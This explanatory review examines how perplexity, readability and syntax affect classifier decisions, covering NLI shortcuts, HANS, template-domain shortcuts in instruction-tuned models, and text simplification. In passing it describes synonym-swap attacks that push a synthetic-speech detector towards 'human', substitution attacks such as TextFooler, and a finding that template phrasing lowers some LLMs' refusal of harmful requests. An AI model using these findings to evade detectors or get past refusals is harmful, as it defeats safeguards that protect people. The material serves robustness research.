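# Linguistic sensitivity of machine-learning classifiers: how perplexity, readability and syntax shift their decisions

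## What perplexity, readability and syntax measure, and how a shift in a decision is counted

A classifier is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate mail, a favourable or an unfavourable review, or a human or a synthetic voice. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples instead of following rules that someone has written down. As a result, two texts that mean the same thing and deserve the same label can receive different ones because one uses a rarer synonym or orders its clauses differently. Linguistic sensitivity is a change of decision caused by a change in wording or structure that does not alter the correct label.

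Researchers who study the effect describe wording with a few standard measures. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Readability scores estimate how hard it is to read, and measures of syntax describe how its sentences are built. These measures respond to different edits, so they are not interchangeable measures of "complexity", and some of them vary greatly on short texts.

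### Scores and thresholds

A classifier usually chooses a label by computing a score. A spam filter, for example, might compute a number between 0 and 1 and block everything above 0.5. If a change of wording lowers the scores of two messages by 0.05 each, one that scored 0.97 stays blocked at 0.92, while one that scored 0.52 drops to 0.47 and gets through. An edit changes the decision only if it moves the score across the threshold, so a small shift matters only for inputs that were already close to it. With more than two labels, the classifier picks the label with the highest score, and the relevant distance is the gap between the top two scores.

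A large shift in a classifier's score can also leave its decision unchanged. In *What You Read Isn't What You Hear*, Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2025) replaced one word with a synonym in each of 1,439 transcripts. They turned both versions into speech with the same text-to-speech program and ran the recordings through AASIST-2, a detector of synthetic speech. One swap raised the probability AASIST-2 gave that the speaker was human from 3.7% to 34.9%, and another raised it from 3.7% to 50.2%. With a cut-off at 50%, only the second swap changes the decision, by 0.2 percentage points, although the first moved the score two thirds as far.

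A count of changed decisions therefore depends on both how far the edits move the scores and how many inputs score near the threshold. A classifier whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 can look robust even when its scores move a great deal. Changing the threshold also changes the count, even without retraining.

### Perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, given the tokens before it (a token is a word or a piece of one). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

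$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at every step would have the same perplexity. If the third token is instead a rare word with probability 0.001, the product falls to 1/8000 and the perplexity rises fivefold, to 20.

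Three tokens with a probability of 0.05 each would also give a perplexity of 20. *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) points out that a single unlikely token, such as a typo, can sharply raise the perplexity of an otherwise ordinary text, and that the final number does not show whether the improbability comes from one token or is spread throughout the text.

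A single word affects perplexity more in a short text than in a long one. Lowering one token's probability from 0.125 to 0.001 in a text of $N$ tokens multiplies the perplexity by $125^{1/N}$, if we ignore any change in the probabilities of later tokens. That is a factor of 5 for three tokens, 1.6 for ten and 1.05 for a hundred.

Measurements on real text show the same instability. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of 2,786 texts from well-rated Wikipedia articles. Perplexity varied widely for texts under 25 tokens, with most values between 100 and 1,000, and became fairly stable only above 100 tokens. The transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues altered average 11 tokens. A sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3 and the next sentence 187.9, but the two together had a perplexity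 of 60.6. Averaging over the tokens would give about 107. The joint value is lower than either sentence's because the model predicts the second sentence with the first as context.

Some of the other results seem odd for a measure used as a stand-in for fluency. Deleting only the last punctuation mark raised the mean perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, although the standard deviations exceed 1,000, so a few extreme texts probably account for much of that difference. Adding a second copy of each text's last ten tokens lowered the mean from 412 to 36, though few readers would consider the repetitive version better.

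A perplexity value also means little without the name of the model that produced it and how it was run. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using GPT-2 Large and one fixed text. Cutting the text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks, so that each prediction can use at least 512 earlier tokens where the text has them, gives 16.44. Perplexity also depends on how the model splits words into tokens.

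The choice of model can bias a comparison between groups of texts. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured Czech texts with a small Llama model because GPT-2 handles Czech poorly. They report entropy, here the logarithm of perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order. Czech texts written by another Llama model had an average entropy of 1.97, against 2.13 for texts by GPT-4o, and they suspect this is because the writing and measuring models were both Llama models. They also found that language learners' grammatical errors raise entropy while their limited vocabulary lowers it, so a text with an ordinary value may still have many errors and a very limited vocabulary.

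Masked language models such as BERT learn to restore hidden tokens from the words on both sides, so they give no left-to-right probability for a sentence. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) proposed a substitute for perplexity called pseudo-perplexity. To compute it, one hides each token in turn, records the log-probability of the correct token given all the others, averages these values over the text and exponentiates the negative of that average. Pseudo-perplexity allows comparison only between models that split words into the same pieces.

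The original method of computing pseudo-perplexity can make a swapped-in synonym look more fluent than it is if the word is rare. When a rare word is split into several pieces, the method hides one piece at a time, and the pieces still visible make the hidden one easier to predict. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed that this inflates the scores of words outside the model's vocabulary, and they corrected it by also hiding the later pieces of the same word.

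### Readability formulas

Readability formulas are much older and need no language model. Rudolf Flesch published his Reading Ease score in 1948, the same year as Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published theirs. With $W$ words, $S$ sentences and $Y$ syllables,

$$\mathrm{Flesch}=206.835-1.015\,\frac{W}{S}-84.6\,\frac{Y}{W}$$

Higher scores on this scale mean the text is easier to read. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) gives the usual interpretation: a score above 60 indicates plain English, and a score below 30 indicates text suited to university graduates.

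Dale and Chall replaced syllables with a list of easy words, about 3,000 in the current version, that American fourth-graders can be expected to know. Any word off the list counts as difficult. If $p$ is the percentage of difficult words,

$$\mathrm{Dale\text{–}Chall}=0.1579\,p+0.0496\,\frac{W}{S}\;\;(+\,3.6365\ \text{if}\ p>5)$$

Here a higher score means the text is harder to read. The two scales run in opposite directions, so a report that "readability rose" is ambiguous unless it names the formula.

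Both formulas give unstable scores for single sentences. Replacing "help" with "assistance" adds two syllables, which lowers the Flesch score by 17 points in a ten-word sentence but by only 1.7 in a hundred-word passage.

The Dale–Chall score also jumps at a threshold. A ten-word sentence of easy words scores 0.5. The first difficult word raises $p$ to 10, which adds 1.6 points and, because 10 is more than 5, also triggers the adjustment of 3.6, bringing the score to 5.7. A second difficult word adds only another 1.6. In any sentence of fewer than twenty words, one difficult word is enough to trigger the adjustment.

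Versions of the formula differ on this adjustment. *Classroom AI* (2026) applies it to texts with more than 5% difficult words, whereas *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing* (2025) gives the formula without it. The swap just described changes the score by 5.2 points with the adjustment and by 1.6 without it. The formula also has rules about which words count as familiar, such as regular plurals and past tenses of words on the list. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* did not use Dale–Chall because it found the additional rules hard to implement correctly.

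*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readability formulas track how easily people read. The study analysed the eye movements of 638 adults reading newspaper paragraphs, some in the original and some in a version simplified by language teachers. Recordings of 360 native speakers came from an existing public dataset, and the study added 278 readers with English as a second language. Easier text should bring shorter fixations, more skipped words and fewer backward jumps, so the study measured how well each scoring method predicted the gain in reading ease from the original to the simplified version. Flesch and Dale–Chall predicted it poorly, as did commercial systems and large language models.

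Simple word properties did better than the readability formulas, and surprisal did best overall. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context, the quantity that perplexity averages. For adult readers of English news, then, a language model's probabilities predict reading effort better than readability formulas do. When a readability score correlates with a classifier's decisions, it is safest to say only that sentence length and the share of long or unlisted words correlate with them.

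### Sentence structure

Measuring syntactic complexity requires a parser, a program that works out which words depend on which and arranges them in a tree. Tree depth is the number of steps in the longest path down from the root. In "The dog barked", the verb is the root, "dog" depends on the verb and "the" depends on "dog", so the depth is two. In "The dog that the neighbour owns barked", the longest path runs from "barked" through "dog", "owns" and "neighbour" to "the", so the depth is four. Nguyen and colleagues use the change in maximum depth between the original and the altered transcript as their measure of syntax.

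Parse-tree depth is a coarse measure. "The court froze the account" and "The account was frozen by the court" both have a depth of two under the widely used Universal Dependencies scheme. Schemes that attach the noun to the preposition give the passive sentence a depth of three. A study that relies on depth alone can therefore detect or miss a change of construction depending on the parser's conventions.

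A part-of-speech sequence keeps more of the word order. It replaces each word with its grammatical category, so the active sentence becomes determiner, noun, verb, determiner, noun, and the passive one gains an auxiliary and a preposition. Comparing the sequences shows where two sentences differ in construction, but it gives a pattern rather than a single number like tree depth. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" changes neither measure, though it can change perplexity and readability considerably.

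### Counting the changed decisions

The plainest count takes pairs of texts with the same meaning. The prediction change rate is the share of pairs to which the classifier gives different labels:

$$\text{prediction change rate}=\frac{\text{pairs with two different labels}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The prediction change rate counts every decision that changes when a text is reworded, regardless of which label is right. It therefore includes changes that cancel out in accuracy. If rewording turns ten correct decisions into errors and ten errors into correct decisions, accuracy stays the same, but the prediction change rate counts all twenty.

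Attacks require other ways of counting shifts in a decision. In a word-substitution attack, a program replaces words in a text that the classifier labels correctly, usually with synonyms or suggestions from a masked language model, until the label changes or the candidate replacements run out. Constraints on similarity and grammar are meant to preserve the text's meaning, but it is often doubtful that they do.

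Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the classifier still labels correctly once the attack has done its work. The attack success rate, which Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, count among the main measures of an attack, leaves out the inputs that the classifier got wrong from the start:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

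Nguyen and colleagues report that one commercial speech detector's accuracy fell from 95% to 32% under attack. Out of 100 synthetic recordings, the detector caught 95 before the attack and 32 under it. Accuracy dropped by 63 points, and the attack's success rate was 66.3% because it changed 63 of the 95 correct decisions. The two figures are close only because the detector started near 100%. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the drop is 30 points and the success rate is 50%.

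An attack success rate and a prediction change rate are not comparable, because an attack gets many tries at each text. If each swap had a 2% chance of changing the label, and swaps were independent, at least one of fifty would succeed for 64% of texts. Real swaps are far from independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows how an attack can have a high success rate even when nearly every individual rewording leaves the label unchanged. The success rate measures what a determined adversary can achieve, and the prediction change rate is a better guide to the risk an ordinary writer runs by choosing one phrase over another.

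### What could explain a shift

Suppose an attack changes the labels a classifier gives to 200 texts, and the altered texts have a higher average perplexity than the originals. At least three explanations fit this observation, so it is not enough to conclude that high perplexity caused the changes. The same three explanations apply to readability and syntax.

Perplexity causes the shift in a decision when a detector computes perplexity and compares it with a cut-off. It may also be the cause when a neural network has learned some internal equivalent.

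A linguistic feature that correlates with a classifier's decisions may only stand in for another feature that changed along with it. When teachers simplified the news articles used by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, the average sentence shrank from 20.8 to 16.9 words, the average word from 4.91 to 4.72 characters, and the mean surprisal from 5.01 to 4.77 bits, which corresponds to a fall in per-word perplexity from about 32 to 27. On such texts, a classifier that responded only to sentence length would still show a clear correlation with perplexity. In speech, even more features change together, because replacing a word also changes the sound and duration.

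The change in perplexity may instead be a by-product of how the attack found its texts. Swapping common words for less common synonyms tends to raise perplexity, whether or not the classifier is sensitive to it. If nearly all candidate edits raise perplexity, nearly all successful edits will too. Selection can also hide an effect. TextFooler, a widely used attack, replaces words only with words of the same part of speech, as Tonni and colleagues note, so the parse tree can barely change. An experiment that uses it is therefore almost certain to find that tree depth "did not matter".

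Correlation is the easiest evidence to gather for choosing between these accounts, but it can mislead even as a first screen. In the Czech training corpus of Al Ali and colleagues, machine-written texts have a mean entropy of 2.14 and human-written texts 3.30. Any competent detector's scores will correlate with entropy across such a corpus, because both differ between the two classes. Al Ali and colleagues therefore compute the correlation within one class at a time, checking, for example, whether human texts with lower entropy receive more machine-like scores. A correlation that remains could still be due to another feature that varies with entropy, but if it disappears, perplexity becomes hard to defend as the main cause.

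Testing the by-product account requires comparing successful edits with failed ones, or with random swaps from the same list of synonyms. If failed and successful edits raise perplexity by the same amount, the rise doesn't explain why some of them worked.

To test whether a feature causes a classifier's decision or only correlates with the cause, researchers have to change that feature, hold the others constant and see whether the decision changes. Holding the others constant is difficult. Deleting a final full stop raises perplexity without changing any words, but the classifier may respond to the missing full stop itself. Splitting a long sentence in two improves both readability scores and keeps almost the same words, but it also changes the parse. Several imperfect edits that agree are better evidence than one that seems to isolate the feature. When no edit isolates it, researchers can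 sometimes use instrumental variables, an econometric technique that relies on an outside source of variation.

Retraining also shows where the sensitivity came from. A class disparity is a systematic linguistic difference between training examples with different labels. In ASVspoof 2019, the dataset used to train most open detectors of synthetic speech, Nguyen and colleagues found that the transcripts of spoofed recordings (speech produced or converted by a machine) are on average 1.59 tokens longer than those of bona fide recordings of people. Length is therefore a potential shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it, since being long does not make a sentence synthetic.

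A disparity in the training data does not prove that a classifier uses it. One check that needs no retraining is the direction of the shift. If longer transcripts go with spoofed speech in training, a detector that relies on length should move its score towards "spoofed" when a transcript is lengthened, and a shift the other way is evidence against the shortcut. A stronger test is to balance the training data so that both labels have the same distribution of the suspect feature, then retrain the classifier. If the sensitivity shrinks, the disparity was at least part of its source, although balancing length will usually balance perplexity and tree depth to some degree too. If the sensitivity remains, it must have another source, such as the pretrained model on which the classifier was built.

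## Entailment and instruction data in which form predicts the label

Researchers have run that kind of retraining test on natural language inference, the task of deciding how two sentences relate. The classifier is given a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise "A man is sleeping on a bench" entails "A person is asleep" and contradicts "The man is running". It neither entails nor contradicts "The man has missed his train", so that pair is neutral. Because the right label depends on both sentences, a classifier that is given only the hypothesis should do little better than one that always picks the most common label, which is right about a third of the time in the largest datasets.

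### Hypotheses that reveal their own label

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote three hypotheses for it: one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that could not be. MultiNLI, a later dataset built in much the same way, takes its premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. People who have to invent many such sentences quickly probably fall back on formulas, which differ from label to label. Researchers call the resulting patterns annotation artefacts.

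Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how well these patterns predict the label by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, a program that considers only the words and two-word sequences in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on genres that appear in the training set and 52.3% on other genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

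Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "sleeping", since sleep rules out almost any other activity a photograph might show. "Cat" is also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses replace specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", or exact numbers with "at least". Neutral hypotheses add a detail missing from the caption, such as "tall" or a purpose clause. The workers' instructions may have encouraged some of these patterns. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed hypothesis and puppies running "to catch a stick" as a neutral one.

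Hypothesis length also helps predict the label in SNLI, as transcript length does in ASVspoof 2019. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar experiment on ten datasets with a neural classifier. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. The gains were smaller, and often zero, on datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs. They also counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI, all in pairs labelled as contradictions.

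The problem also occurs when hypotheses are not crowd-written. On a dataset that a program had converted from another task, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system with access to both sentences. Many hypotheses in that dataset assert that something "was sentient", and a classifier can guess that this is true of experts and false of a campaign. Such guesses arguably rely on knowledge about the world, so success without the premise does not always indicate a flaw in the wording.

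Another of the ten datasets, FN+, contains a cue closer to perplexity. A program built its hypotheses by replacing words in the premise with candidate paraphrases. "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the framework works", which is entailed, and "That is the way the system creations", which is not. The hypothesis-only classifier gained almost nothing on entailed pairs but scored 76.3% on not-entailed pairs, against a baseline of 56.8%. Poliak and colleagues then checked samples by hand for grammaticality. Among not-entailed hypotheses, 20% of those the classifier labelled correctly were grammatical, compared with 38% of those it mislabelled. Among entailed hypotheses, the figures were 88% and 68%. Each comparison stays within one class, so the classifier probably did respond to broken grammar or something close to it. A language model would usually assign such sentences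 a high perplexity, but this evidence comes from judgements of grammaticality, not measurements of perplexity.

Deleting examples whose wording gives away the label does not reliably fix the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that after removing every contradiction containing "no", the word appears mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a new cue. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead. The later paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does this by having a language model rewrite the premise so that the same suspicious word sequence occurs with two conflicting labels.

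### Whether a classifier with both sentences uses the cue

A hypothesis-only result shows that a cue exists, but not that a classifier with access to the premise relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting the test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three standard models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts.

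The 72.7% also means that the model must have used something other than the hypothesis-only classifier's cues, most plausibly the premise. That classifier is wrong on every hard example by definition, so a model that followed exactly the same cues would score zero on them. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, designed a more direct test. They selected examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that depended on the hypothesis alone would still predict the original label. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise, in which the girl is walking the ox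 in a green field, contradicts this. The new premise has her sitting on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which entails it.

RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on both sentences of SNLI pairs, mostly changed its answer correctly. Its accuracy averaged 73% over 300 edited SNLI pairs and reached 90% where a contradiction had become an entailment. Where a neutral pair had become an entailment, it was right for only 42% (21 of 50 pairs), although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70%. A neutral hypothesis usually contains an invented detail, and the model may have kept treating such details as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed them. The same model scored 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set, though hand-edited pairs may simply be harder.

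A classifier can thus learn a cue and still usually override it when the premise supports a different label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learn from examples in the prompt. It found that models given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper is therefore too strong, and researchers have to test each model's reliance on each cue.

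### HANS: a test set where overlap misleads

Some cues, such as word overlap, depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect them. Gururangan and colleagues note in passing that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. If the three labels were equally common, labeling every such hypothesis "entailment" would be correct about 96% of the time.

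McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, asked whether models trained on MultiNLI had learned rules of this kind. They defined three. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it entails any unbroken stretch of its own text. Under the constituent heuristic, it entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. Each rule is a special case of the one before, and each is usually right in MultiNLI:

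| Heuristic | A pair it wrongly labels as entailment | MultiNLI pairs that support it | MultiNLI pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

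To test whether models had learned the heuristic, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote thirty sentence patterns and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The heuristic gives the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

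All four models did well on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, and BERT reached about 84% accuracy. On HANS, they labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly but in most cases scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

Among these patterns, BERT did best on pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where it scored 50%. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

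People do not make the same errors. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI and averaged 76% accuracy on it, but they did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). Three linguists who were unfamiliar with the project averaged 97%.

The swapped pairs help separate explanations. The two sentences in each pair have the same words, length and tree depth, so their readability scores are identical, and their perplexities are unlikely to differ much. None of these measures, applied to either sentence alone, would explain why BERT fails.

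HANS also shows the reverse of linguistic sensitivity, in which a classifier makes the same decision even though a change in structure has changed the correct label. A shortcut can cause either error.

### What happened when the training data changed

A low score on HANS could reflect the training data or a limit of the models themselves. BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information but had not learned to apply it to inference. To test the data's role, McCoy and colleagues retrained all four models on MultiNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built on the HANS patterns, an increase of about 8%. None of the new pairs came from the test itself.

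The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order and continued to fail on patterns that depend on it. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, so retraining did not hurt its performance on ordinary pairs.

McCoy and colleagues counted the disparity, tested the models on examples where it misleads, then repaired the data and tested again. A claim about a shortcut needs all three steps. Without the last one, the models' design could still have caused the failures.

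The models might have memorised the thirty patterns, so McCoy and colleagues retrained them with some patterns left out and tested them on the missing ones. BERT handled swapped subjects and objects perfectly without having seen that pattern in the added data. It also improved on a separate set of comparative sentences, greatly on short ones and modestly on long ones.

Other results were worse than before the repair. In one run they left out two patterns that open with a subordinate clause. BERT's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% on "unless" sentences, which do not entail the clause, but fell from 100% to 3% on "because" sentences, which do. It had apparently learned that an opening subordinate clause signals non-entailment. Counterexamples can therefore replace a broad shortcut with a narrower one, and a test that uses only the repaired patterns will not detect this.

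### Newer and larger models

Small models like BERT, which dates from 2018, still fail the test. *UNMASK* (2026) compares six methods of removing shortcuts, with BERT as a starting point. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT scored 9.5% on the non-entailed overlap pairs, 1.4% on the subsequence pairs and 5.3% on the constituent pairs, averaged over three runs. The method with the best overall result for BERT raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%. Its overall accuracy on HANS was 65%, compared with 50% for always answering "entailment". *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned baseline models called 94.7% of HANS pairs entailments, almost twice the true share.

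Large language models do not need fine-tuning for the task, because a prompt can describe it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested base models without instruction tuning on HANS and four other inference benchmarks. They used three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. On HANS, the models did poorly with no worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one, and larger models were more accurate. HANS was almost absent from the pretraining data that the team checked, so the models are unlikely to have improved by memorising test items.

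However, overall accuracy is a weak measure here. A model could score 75% by correctly labelling three quarters of each kind of pair, or by correctly labelling every entailed pair and half of the others. Only the second result would indicate that the model uses the old heuristics.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 52.3% on HANS, close to chance. Some of the model's attention heads (components that pass information between words) help it link a displaced phrase to its place in the sentence. Multiplying the output of a few of these heads by 1.5 raised accuracy to 54.9%. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that the model has more grammatical information than it normally uses for inference.

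A different test suggests that models can also use meaning as a shortcut. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compares questions about nested sentences that share a structure but differ in plausibility. A model that worked out the structure should do equally well on both, but in some cases the models relied on semantic shortcuts instead. Such sentences are rare in natural text, so the result is better evidence of how models process sentences than of how often users will encounter the error.

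Size and worked examples help, but small and fine-tuned models still fail HANS much as BERT did in 2019. It is unclear whether the largest models have lost the heuristics or only use them less, because their scores are not broken down by label.

### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

Instruction-tuned models learn from large collections of tasks, and each task often comes with its own stock phrasing. A model could therefore learn to recognise the task by its phrasing. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, tested this using syntactic templates, which are part-of-speech sequences that recur often in a text collection. They call a template $\tau$ spuriously predictive in a domain $d$, such as geography or film, when it is significantly more frequent there than in the data as a whole:

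$$P(\tau\mid d)\gg P(\tau)$$

Here the class disparity is between subject areas rather than labels. In the paper's opening example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsensical string meant to keep the same grammatical pattern. The model could have memorised that Paris goes with France, so a controlled experiment has to rule that out.

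Shaib and colleagues took pairs of entities from a database of Wikipedia facts, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre. They gave each type of relation its own template. For countries, the template linked the subject and object with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They kept the wording vague so that no single word would reveal the topic. The training set had 21,606 examples covering 17 relations. They fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-2, an open family of language models, at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

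At test time the model had to complete a pair using either the template it had learned for that relation or one from another domain. Each template came in several versions: the original words, synonyms, antonyms, random words of the same parts of speech, and a paraphrase with a different structure. The instruction-tuned models had these accuracies, first with the pair's own template and then with another domain's:

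| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The paper's abstract reports a mean effect of 0.51 ± 0.06 without defining the figure. These values match the mean and standard deviation of the fall in accuracy with the original wording across all six models, base and instruction-tuned, so the effect is a loss of about 51 percentage points. The larger models lost about as much as the smallest.

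The experiment by Shaib and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that syntax can override meaning. They base it mainly on how little accuracy fell when antonyms were used in the same template. But the antonym version of the country prompt has the subject "lack a superficial detachment" with the object, which still more or less means being associated with it. Random words preserve the part-of-speech sequence exactly, yet accuracy with the pair's own template fell to between 0.13 and 0.24. Those prompts should also have worked if the sequence alone were the cue. Accuracy seems to depend on both the template and reasonably fluent wording.

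The vague prompts create another difficulty, because only the template indicates whether the answer should be a country or a genre. Given Catalonia in a template it had learned for "instance of", the model answered "province". This was scored as an error because the expected answer was "Spain", but the prompt did not ask for a country. The experiment is good evidence that OLMo-2 learns to identify a task by its sentence pattern when the training data make that pattern decisive. Showing that the model follows the pattern over the meaning would require prompts that clearly specify what kind of answer is wanted.

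### The same test on existing models

Prompts from real instruction data do state the task. Shaib and colleagues took theirs from FlanV2, a collection that pairs each task with a fixed set of templates and that formed part of OLMo-2-7B's training data. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets (Sentiment140) and natural language inference (E-SNLI). Outsiders cannot easily determine which template was paired with which example in training, so the team inferred it from the model's answers. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with it, and as cross-domain if the model failed. They then replaced words in both groups of prompts with synonyms and measured accuracy again.

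On the tweets, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on in-domain prompts and 0.48 on cross-domain prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 on both. On the inference task, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.61 and 0.46, GPT-4o scored 0.44 and 0.21, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.84 and 0.81. The abstract lists Llama-4-Maverick among the affected models, but the paper's discussion attributes the model's steady scores to memorised answers.

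The way the prompts are sorted produces part of these gaps. If a model fails on a prompt, it will often fail again when a few words are replaced with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. A model that handled some phrasings badly for reasons unrelated to subject area would show a similar drop. The results are therefore solid evidence that phrasing affects accuracy, but weaker evidence that a link between template and domain is responsible. Shaib and colleagues call the findings for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models. They also report that links between template and domain can make OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

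This study creates a disparity and tests where it misleads models but, unlike the work on HANS, does not repair the data. MIT's article on the research reports that the team did not explore mitigation and may try training data with more varied templates.

An experiment in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to that last step. Models trained on Tülu 3, the instruction collection that includes the FlanV2 subset, tend to write "i hope it is correct" when they answer two-part mathematics questions. The study varied how many training examples of this type contained the phrase. When none did, the trained model never produced it, which rules out pretraining as the source. Otherwise, how often the model wrote the phrase depended on the mix of examples with and without it. The experiment concerned a harmless phrase rather than a wrong answer, but it shows that a link between question form and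 response in instruction data can cause a model's behaviour, and that editing the data can remove that behaviour.

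## Simplified and noisy text: which edits change the prediction

Researchers built HANS pairs and artificial templates to expose a weakness, but editors also rewrite text just to make it easier to read. Text simplification replaces rare words, splits long sentences and drops detail, mostly for readers with learning difficulties or a limited command of the language. It should preserve topic and tone, so a topic or sentiment classifier should give the original and simplified versions the same label.

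*Simpler becomes Harder* (Anschütz, Mosca and Groh, 2024) tested whether classifiers change their predictions when text is simplified. The team used ten ready-made classifiers from Hugging Face. The four English ones label topic, sentiment, emotion and fake news, and the six German and Italian ones cover topic, sentiment, emotion or toxicity. The pairs of original and simplified text came from six existing corpora. Newsela was by far the largest, with 61,000 samples from English news articles that language experts had rewritten at four levels of difficulty. The two German corpora had about 2,100 pairs and the three Italian ones about 3,000, with some overlap. In all six corpora, people either wrote the simplifications or matched them to the originals. The team avoided automatic rewriting because an earlier study of style transfer found that many machine rewrites changed the correct label.

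Simplifying a sentence changed the classifier's prediction about 20% of the time on average and up to 50% of the time on Newsela, even though nobody had tailored the sentences to any classifier. In all three languages, stronger simplification changed predictions more often.

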